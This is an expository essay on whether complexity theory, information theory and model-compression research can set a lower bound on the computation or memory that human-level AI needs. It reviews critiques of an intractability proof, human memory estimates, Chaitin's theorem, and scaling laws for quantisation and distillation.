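Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses 𝒟 for two different things. 𝒟, the distribution from which Ingenia draws examples, starts out as the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof it becomes whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a computer can draw examples from it efficiently. The paper's appendix assumes a learning method that works for all such distributions. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the others, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

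Some of those other distributions are unlearnable if cryptography works. For example, the label could be one bit of a message encrypted with a secret key. A method that cannot predict that bit may still be able to learn what people say when asked the time.

The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally to any other learning task. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the same argument, learning to classify those photographs would be intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 would also be intractable, although a few lines of code can check this.

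Van Rooij has treated as important the requirement that a computer can sample efficiently from the distribution, since this rules out some impossible sources. Guerzhoy replies that the requirement still allows far too many distributions, including ones in which people mostly produce ungrammatical strings. A better defence might be that nobody knows the exact distribution of human behaviour, so Ingenia needs a method that would work whatever it turned out to be. But Ingenia only has to succeed with the actual distribution, and can check whether a program does so by testing it on fresh examples, as in the proof.

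The proof's supporters could also look for human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and the results of some algorithms are very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy sees two problems with this. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become easy, and leaving them out makes the task artificial. No program can predict a message encrypted by hand with a secret pad of random letters, but neither can another person. People may also only follow algorithms close to well-known ones, whose code could be in the training data.

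A successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because they are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Proving that no method has a suitable bias for human behaviour would require facts about human behaviour.

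The reduction holds for a learner that must handle every distribution a computer can sample from efficiently, but Guerzhoy is right that the result doesn't carry over to people. The claim to have found a lower bound on the computation really needed fails for the same reason. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution makes it harder, perhaps enormously so. The argument still shows that, under standard assumptions, some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

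The theorem also does not show that the computation required is "astronomical" for situations of any particular length because, like the theorem about chess, it only concerns how running time grows with length. For example, a running time of 2^(n^0.1) eventually grows faster than every fixed power of n, but it is only about 16 steps for a situation of a million bits.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard. Language models seem to contradict this. A program that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would match a human writer's choice 0.002% of the time, and even small trained models match it thousands of times as often. But the standard concerns performance as situations grow ever longer, so tests at a fixed length can neither refute nor support the claim.

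Van Rooij and colleagues also make a more modest claim, which is easier to defend. They argue that human-level AI is inevitable only if there is a feasible procedure that is bound to find it, and that nobody has proved there is one. This is true, but it is also true of most engineering projects, and engineers can have good reasons to expect success without a proof.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. In an article from the same year, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale, but much of the article is about explanation. Radboud University reports their comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood the tides. A model may similarly predict behaviour without explaining anything about the mind. This warning to psychologists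 is reasonable whether or not human-like AI is hard to build.

### Evolution, relevance and complex systems

Evolution produced people, so the computation it used is an upper bound, even if a gigantic one, on the computation needed to find a human-level system. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that anyone who thinks that physical processes produced human language and that producing it is intractable must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. But a theorem about how computation grows with problem size does not make any single event improbable, and evolution had billions of years.

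Guerzhoy also sorts other sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to. Many claim that machines cannot learn a skill from a feasible amount of data. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument about the computation that thinking itself requires. He argued in 2000 that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is to work out which of your beliefs a change affects. If you move a cup, its location changes but its colour does not, and in principle any belief might be relevant. The general problem is intractable, but Guerzhoy notes that Fodor does not claim people always solve it exactly. Someone might forget that the cup was holding down a pile of papers, and a human-level machine could make the same mistake.

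Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion without using complexity theory. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture. They add that people act in open-ended environments that are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over the past are no guide to the future. If they are right, no amount of computation is enough, so there is no minimum to find. But a machine can match a person at a task without modelling the person, as chess programs do. People also cope with environments they cannot predict, so it is unclear why a machine would need to predict them.

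### Hard problems and useful answers

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen disputes the broader argument that AI can never be much more capable than people because both face the same hard problems. He responds, among others, to the technology writer Ramez Naam, who assumed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence. Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability is enough to design √2 times the intelligence, and √2 is about 70% of 2.) Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself.

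He mainly argues that hardness theorems usually concern exact answers for every possible input, which useful work rarely requires. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Satisfiability problems that come from planning tasks can be very large and still easy to solve. One program solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write out the formula.

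A program can get around even a proven lower bound by using known facts about its inputs. Sorting a million items only by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs, which takes about a million steps. Engineers can also change the task, for example by putting white lines on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that navigates less well than a person.

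Some problems are hard on almost every input, and good ciphers depend on them. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), which otherwise agrees with Gwern, predicts that even a superintelligence would be unable to break some ciphers. But people cannot break those ciphers either, so a machine can fail to break them and still perform at human level.

Gwern adds that a small advantage can have large effects, because it compounds. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is 99.8%. An AI could therefore greatly affect the world even if it could solve problems only slightly larger than people can.

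These arguments are a good reply to people who use complexity classes to argue that AI's capabilities are limited. They don't establish a lower bound on computation, and Gwern doesn't claim that they do. The travelling salesman tour and the satisfiability solver only provide upper bounds for particular inputs. He concludes that establishing a real limit on AI would need a much more detailed analysis, connecting computing resources to performance on particular tasks and then to results in the world.

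### Hardness of what?

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that predictions about superintelligence rely on a word with no technical definition, and that computational complexity is a sounder basis. He is right that "intelligence" lacks such a definition, but this also limits what complexity theory can prove about it, because a hardness theorem needs an exactly defined task. Van Rooij and colleagues defined one, but only by allowing any distribution to represent human behaviour. *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that, in general, once someone makes a claim like theirs precise enough to prove, the theorem usually no longer bears on what AI systems or people can do.

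Guerzhoy suggests one possible standard for language, that people, including experts who check the facts and reasoning, cannot tell a system's output from a person's in any context. Engineers could test a system against that standard, at least approximately. A theorem about it would need a mathematical description of the judges, so it would have the same gap as a theorem about recognising dogs. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a proof that such a system is possible.

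## What information theory says must be stored

Hardness theorems apply only to exactly defined tasks, but information theory can set a minimum on memory using only the number of different sets of answers a system might have to give.

Suppose an examiner tosses a coin 1,000 times, shows you the results, and later asks about one of the tosses. You don't know which one it will be, so you have to be ready to answer about any of them. There are 2^1,000 possible sets of results. If your memory had fewer possible states than that, at least two different sets would leave it in the same state. You would then give the same answers for both, and be wrong about at least one toss in one of them. A system that can answer any of N independent yes/no questions without error therefore needs at least N bits of memory, whatever program it runs.

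### Entropy and the shortest program

The answers to most questions are more predictable than coin tosses, and entropy measures how many bits it takes, on average, to record them. Miller (1956) describes one bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, such as whether a man is over or under six feet tall when the chances are even. Deciding among four equally likely alternatives takes two bits. When the alternatives are not equally likely, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them, where p is each one's probability. For example, if nine men in ten are under six feet, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per man. A good code can record the answers for 1,000 men in about 470 bits on average.

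Allowing errors also reduces the minimum. A system that is allowed to get one in ten coin tosses wrong needs to store only about 531 bits for 1,000 tosses.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution over messages. For a single string of bits, the corresponding measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. There are fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the million-bit strings can have a program that short.

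The exact figure depends on the programming language. In the discussion printed with Bennett (1994), *Complexity in the Universe*, someone asks about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever you press "H". Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, replies that using such a machine as the standard would change complexities by at most a constant, but the constant would be as large as the genome's information content. Anyone who claims that a human-level system must store a certain number of bits therefore has to specify which hardware and software don't count towards the total.

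### What a person remembers

In 1950 Alan Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game (now called the Turing test), at least against a blind man. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits, and he thought most of it probably held visual impressions. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 digits. His figure of 10^9 was a guess, though he calculated that sixty people each writing 1,000 digits of program a day could produce about 10^9 digits in fifty years.

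Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, arrived at about the same figure from experiments. Merkle describes them in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. To allow for correct guesses, Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the amount retained by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, or somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime.

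Another of Landauer's methods treats each remembered picture as a random code. With 14 bits there are 16,384 possible codes, so after 1,000 pictures, a new one would match a stored code by chance about 6% of the time. He could therefore estimate the number of bits per picture from how often people wrongly recognised new pictures, and his estimates were between 10 and 14.

Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also covers whatever people happen to remember, and much of that, such as the layout of a childhood kitchen, is no use for writing reports. But Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than the facts take up. If so, 10^9 bits of memory might not be enough for a machine.

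### A language in 1.5 megabytes

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated only how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language. They counted the bits needed to pick out, from all the possibilities a learner might have had to consider, what the speaker learned, and their best guess is about 12.5 million.

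| Knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The syntax figure is surprisingly small. An 11-word sentence can be divided into nested phrases in 16,796 ways, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up these bit counts for 111 textbook sentences covering a wide range of constructions.

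To estimate how much people store about word frequencies, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. They concluded that people distinguish about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. This calculation assumes that people are always wrong when both words have the same frequency level. But a guess would be right half the time, so the result fits about two levels, or one bit per word. This correction reduces the total by less than 1%.

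Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess. It assumes 40,000 words and idioms, each with a meaning that is a point in a 300-dimensional space, at one bit per dimension. The low estimate assumes that a child already has 40,000 concepts and only has to match them with words. There are 40,000! ways to do that, so specifying the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits.

Neither method counts the concepts themselves. Three hundred bits may place "accordion" close to "concertina", but a system must also store what the dimensions stand for and how to recognise an accordion by sight or sound. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out knowledge of which words tend to follow which and of how people use language in context. Their low estimate, which they call a lower bound, is the bottom of a rough range, and nobody has shown that a fluent system needs at least that much.

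A speaker also has to remember the conversation so far. *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* describes how to measure the memory of earlier words needed to predict later ones with a given accuracy. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* points out that predictions cannot be more accurate than the stored information allows, so each level of accuracy requires a strict minimum of memory. If a story begins with one of 1,024 equally likely names and ends with the same name, a system that always predicts the final name correctly must carry at least 10 bits from beginning to end. But the amount is tiny compared with 10^9.

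### Ten bits per second

Information theory can also measure how fast people act on information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist copies 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random characters.

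Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure for perception. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

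These rates include only what affects the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, read 10 times per second. This estimate is too high because it treats each reading as independent of the last, when a joint can move only so far in a tenth of a second. Sauerbrei is probably still right about walking, but his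 objection matters more for a robot than for a machine that does desk work.

Zheng and Meister also consider whether people unconsciously take in far more than they can report. They cite experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The edges a kitten sees normally span 180 degrees of orientation, but these kittens saw only about 40. Learning this narrower range takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The calculation is right, but it covers only one property of what a kitten sees, so it is weak evidence about unconscious learning in general.

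If people take in only 10 bits per second, someone who did so for 100 years without sleeping would absorb less than 4 gigabytes, as Peter Cook (2026) calculates in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. This is about thirty times Landauer's figure, but far below Cook's upper bound on the brain's capacity, which is roughly 50 terabytes based on its number of synapses. These figures are all upper limits on what a person can store, so they do not set a minimum for a machine.

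A low output rate does not imply little computation either. A chess program that chooses among 30 legal moves outputs about five bits per move, whether it calculates for a millisecond or a week.

### Why nobody can prove that a string is complex

The counting argument works for coin tosses because every set of results is possible. The facts a person knows are one particular string, so proving that they cannot fit into fewer than, for example, 10^9 bits requires a lower bound on that string's Kolmogorov complexity. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that lower bounds above a certain size cannot be proved. For any consistent formal system whose proofs a computer can check, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its complexity is greater than L.

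To see why, imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then prints that string. Suppose the proof checker and the search take up 10,000 bits, and the number 20,000 takes another 15. If the search ever succeeded, this program of about 10,015 bits would print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. So no such proof can exist, even though nearly all strings of a million bits have a complexity far above 20,000 bits.

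We can prove that a string is simple by exhibiting a short program for it, but as Bennett notes, we cannot in general prove that a string is random. Output that looks random can come from a short program. Turing, for example, set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. Someone who treated the replies to all 10^16 possible numbers as independent would conclude that the machine stored about 5 × 10^17 bits. Similarly, facts that look independent to a psychologist may follow from a much smaller set.

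Chaitin's theorem concerns programs with no time limit. If there is a time limit, a computer could in principle run every program up to a certain length until the limit and confirm that none of them prints the string. There are far too many programs to do this in practice, but the theorem does not rule out a proof that none of them prints it in time. It also does not rule out proofs of lower bounds on circuit size, because there are only finitely many circuits of any given size and each one halts.

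### Predictors that must be complex

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) applies similar reasoning to learning. A predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

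The proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence only has to contain the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits.

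Legg also proved that for large enough n, a formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, as in Chaitin's argument, a short program could search for such a proof and output a predictor that has to be long, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that this limit applies once n is on the order of 1,000 bits. He concludes that beyond some point, researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

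This is not a minimum for human-level intelligence. People cannot learn every sequence of even modest complexity, as Turing's challenge suggests, so a machine can match them without learning them all. A very simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 gets every bit right once the tosses end.

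The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are also practically impossible to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that can learn any sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit with the first one whose output matches. After 100 bits, it may have to run 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps. With unlimited time, a short program can therefore replace a large store of knowledge about any sequence we are likely to meet.

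Legg points out that the proof also works if complexity includes running time, because reversing the predictor's guess takes almost no time. For example, a predictor that does a billion operations per bit fails on a sequence that takes slightly more than a billion operations per bit to generate. This is a lower bound on computation, but it applies to a machine that must learn every sequence anyone could generate with that much computation, which is far more than a person can do.

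### From bits to operations

Suppose human-level performance requires 10^9 bits of stored knowledge. Experiments suggest that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a network would need 250 to 500 million parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, it would use 0.5 to 1 billion FLOP per token, which would take the 1995 home computer 10 to 20 seconds. If Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits were enough, the network would use about 6 to 12 million FLOP per token, which would take the computer at most a quarter of a second.

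This conversion assumes that the network uses every parameter for every token. A dense network does, but no theorem requires it. A mixture of experts is a sparse network with many of its parameters divided into blocks, and a small component called a router selects which blocks to run for each token. A network with 500 million parameters in 64 equal blocks, running two blocks per token, would use about 16 million parameters and about 31 million FLOP for each token, plus a little for the router. It would still store all 10^9 bits.

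Retrieval can reduce the number further. Suppose a sorted list outside the network holds 10 million facts of 100 bits each, again 10^9 bits in total. A program can find any one of them with about 24 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part of the list still to search. Similarly, someone who looks up a fact in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* reads one article, not all of Turing's 2 × 10^9 digits.

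Some knowledge, such as grammar, is needed for nearly every token, and working out which facts are relevant also takes computation. A system that relied heavily on retrieval might therefore do much more work than these examples suggest. But the need to store 10^9 bits by itself implies only that the system must read the question and at least some of the stored bits relevant to the answer.

Storage does imply a minimum number of gates, because a circuit has no memory apart from its wiring. A billion yes/no questions have 2^(10^9) possible sets of answers. By the same count as for Shannon's theorem, there are far fewer circuits with 18 million gates, so nearly all of those sets need more gates than that. Eighteen million gates is almost four times the hypothetical 4n bound for the photograph, but it is only enough for about 1,150 additions of 64-bit floating-point numbers, while the dense network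 does at least 500 million FLOP per token. The answers people give may also be among the rare sets that need fewer gates.

### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

A task can also require few bits but a very large number of operations. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody knows how to get from them to perfect play without an enormous computation. Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth for such cases. Roughly, an object is deep if producing it from a short description takes a very long computation.

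Bennett's exact definition starts with a computer running a random program. An object is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if programs that finish within t steps contribute less than a fraction 2^−b of the total probability of producing it. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the best way to produce them is to print them from a copy in the program. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because a short program can calculate them but every known short program takes a while to run. Bennett notes that their depth remains unproved.

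He does give an example of a string that is provably deep if it is longer than a few thousand bits. It is the output of a procedure that simulates every program for up to 2^N steps, then prints the first N-bit string that a random program has less than a 2^(−N/2) chance of producing in that time. For N = 5,000, any program that prints this string within 2^5,000 steps (about 10^1,505) must be more than 2,500 bits long. Otherwise a random program would have too high a chance of producing it. The procedure can be written in far fewer bits, but carrying it out would take longer than any physical computer could run.

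Once the string is known, though, a program can store its 5,000 bits and print them immediately. Depth measures the computation needed to get from a short description to the finished object, so it is more relevant to finding a human-level program than to running one. Bennett considers fossils deep, and even the pull-tab of a beer can, because they are plausible only as products of a long evolution. A human-level program might also be deep, with a short description in terms of some learning process but no quick way to produce the program from it. Proving that would require showing that no equally simple process could have produced the program faster.

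## How far trained models can be compressed

Compressing a trained network can lower the upper bound on the computation a task needs. Engineers look for a smaller network that does the task nearly as well, by storing each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation), removing parameters (pruning), or training a small network to imitate the large one (distillation). If the smaller network passes a test, the computation it uses is a new upper bound for that test. A failed attempt does not establish a lower bound, because another method or starting network might produce an equally small network that passes.

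### Fewer bits per number

Quantising a network to 4 bits means choosing a scale for each group of parameters and rounding each parameter to the nearest of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. A network with a billion parameters shrinks from 2 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits to 500 megabytes. This doesn't simplify the arithmetic, because the processor converts the parameters back to higher precision before multiplying. The network may still run faster, since moving parameters out of memory often takes longer than multiplying them. To simplify the arithmetic, engineers also have to round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. The number of operations stays the same, but each one takes fewer gates. An 8-bit multiplication takes roughly a sixtieth of the gates of a 64-bit one.

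Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits to measure how much the rounding costs. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their law is

loss = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. N_eff, the effective number of parameters, is the real number multiplied by three factors, one each for the precision of the parameters, the activations, and the keys and values that attention stores. Each factor has the form 1 − e^(n − P/γ), where P is the number of bits. The fitted constants are A = 4,299, B = 18,060, α = β = 0.4965 and E = 2.76. For the parameters, γ is 2.67 and n is 0.30, so rounding them alone to 4 bits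 leaves a model about as good as an unrounded one with 70% as many parameters. Matching a 16-bit model with a billion parameters would take about 1.4 billion 4-bit ones. They would fill 0.7 gigabytes instead of 2, but the model would do about 40% more operations.

The activations are more sensitive (γ = 2.21, n = 1.41). The table shows the results of applying the fitted constants to a model that uses the same precision throughout, on the assumption, also made by Kumar and colleagues, that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits.

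| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed to match an unrounded model | Cost of running it (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1.01 times as many | 1.00 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.21 times | 0.60 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.35 times | 0.59 |
| 5 | 43% | 2.34 times | 0.73 |
| 4 | 19% | 5.24 times | 1.30 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that 7 or 8 bits is best for training and that going below 4 bits would make models disproportionately large. But the number of gates in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and if computation is measured in gates, the same constants put the best precision at 5 or 6 bits. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data, and they checked their predictions only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

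Within three months, a better training method had lowered the best precision from 7 or 8 bits to about 4. In January 2025, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reported that a law of this kind fitted low-precision floating-point training poorly. In February, *QuEST* (2025) presented a training method that stays stable with one-bit parameters and activations, and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits. Multiplying two one-bit numbers, each either +1 or −1, takes a single gate. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) further improves training at very low precision, and still uses an effective number of parameters that falls with the number of bits.

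Engineers often round a model's parameters only after training. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, each bit of precision removed multiplies the loss that rounding adds by about 5.4, and training on four times as many tokens doubles it. They tentatively suggest that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so rounding destroys more of it. Beyond a certain amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse while still improving the unrounded one. The lowest precision at which a model still works therefore depends on its training as well as its size and the task.

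### Removing parameters and training a copy

Pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least, such as those closest to zero. It can save both memory and operations, but often by a smaller fraction than the share of parameters removed. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 4-bit parameters fills 67 million bits. Removing half the parameters leaves 34 million bits, but the program must also record which positions it kept. At one bit per position, that adds 17 million bits, so the saving is only a quarter. The processor also has to be able to skip the missing parameters, or it will do as many multiplications as before. Removing whole layers avoids both problems but gives the engineer less choice about what to remove.

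Engineers look for the limit by removing more and more of a trained model until its scores drop too far. Further training can restore much of the lost performance, so the limit they find depends on how much effort they put into recovery. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of compression, which shrinks the memory that attention uses while the model runs. At the strongest compression, scores stayed clearly lower after further training alone, but an extra recovery stage brought them back to a competitive level.

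In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to match the probabilities that a large network, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text, which shows only which token came next. A student with a billion parameters needs a tenth of the memory and operations of a teacher with 10 billion. However, training can take more computation than it would without a teacher. If the student learns from 100 billion tokens, its own training takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and running the teacher on those tokens takes another 2 × 10^21.

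Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted this law for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and L̃ is the loss it would have reached by learning from the text directly. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, as in an ordinary scaling law. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves. The law fits the measured losses to within about 1%. (Some students did better than their teachers, although the formula, read literally, always gives the student a higher loss.)

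When a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model, improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their sizes. They also found that a student trained directly on text always catches up with a distilled one of the same size, given enough data or computation. So a student that fails to imitate a very good teacher may still be large enough for the task, and might learn it from a weaker teacher or from more text.

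### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a network can hold. They trained models on synthetic facts in the form of triples such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Because they had made up the data, they could calculate how many bits it contained. They found that a model stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after its parameters are rounded to 8 bits, and can use that knowledge to answer questions. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

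Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on larger and larger datasets until the amount memorised levelled off. The two figures probably differ because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that a model could produce when asked, while Morris and colleagues counted everything it had memorised.

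Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that models can store *only* 2 bits per parameter is too strong, because their own experiments show that capacity changes with the length of training, the architecture and the quality of the data. Putting the name of the source website in front of each training text raised capacity significantly. A 16-bit parameter can hold 16 bits if someone writes data into it directly. The measured capacities are therefore limits of current training methods, and a better method might come closer to 16 bits per parameter.

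The counting argument used for the coin tosses also sets a strict limit on compression. A network of one-bit parameters cannot hold more than one bit per parameter. If a model has stored 2 bits of random facts per parameter, rounding each parameter to one bit must destroy at least half of that information, whatever the rounding method.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) calculates how limited memory leads to errors. If a model has B bits of memory for M random facts, each with K equally likely answers, it must get some facts wrong whenever B/M is less than log₂ K. Storing a billion such facts with 1,024 possible answers each takes 10 billion bits. By the standard formula, a model with only 5 billion bits must get at least 40% of them wrong. Real facts are not random, and the paper presents its calculation as a baseline for facts without structure, not as a model of all knowledge. If you know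 that a town is in Portugal, you can probably guess what language its council uses, but you still have to memorize the year its bridge opened.

### Rare facts and reasoning

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li, the chief scientist of the company Pine AI, tested whether newer models store such facts more efficiently. The test used 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the speciality of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

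Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the release date made almost no difference to scores at a given size. They rose by 0.13 points a month, and the true trend could easily be zero. On three comparison tests, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), 0.8 on MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam) and only 0.03 on SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each comparison test covers only 10 to 30 models, and the models' makers reported the scores themselves, but the difference between facts and reasoning is large.

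Li first published the work to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, but those estimates did badly under scrutiny. In the forum post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC showed that the code did not score answers as the paper described, and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of such models. The flat trend, however, hardly changed when Sturb and LawrenceC compared only models from the same company or the same family, or changed the scoring. Li's revised paper, which drops 89 questions, also finds this trend.

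Li takes the flat trend as evidence that facts cannot be compressed. Random facts can't be, but the trend doesn't show that these models have reached their storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store all of Wikipedia, yet the model of that size that Li used to sort the questions failed every question in the third level. Developers may not care about such facts. A commenter on the forum post doubts that training models on very obscure knowledge is worthwhile, and if nobody tries to improve recall of these facts, it can stay flat for years without being near a limit.

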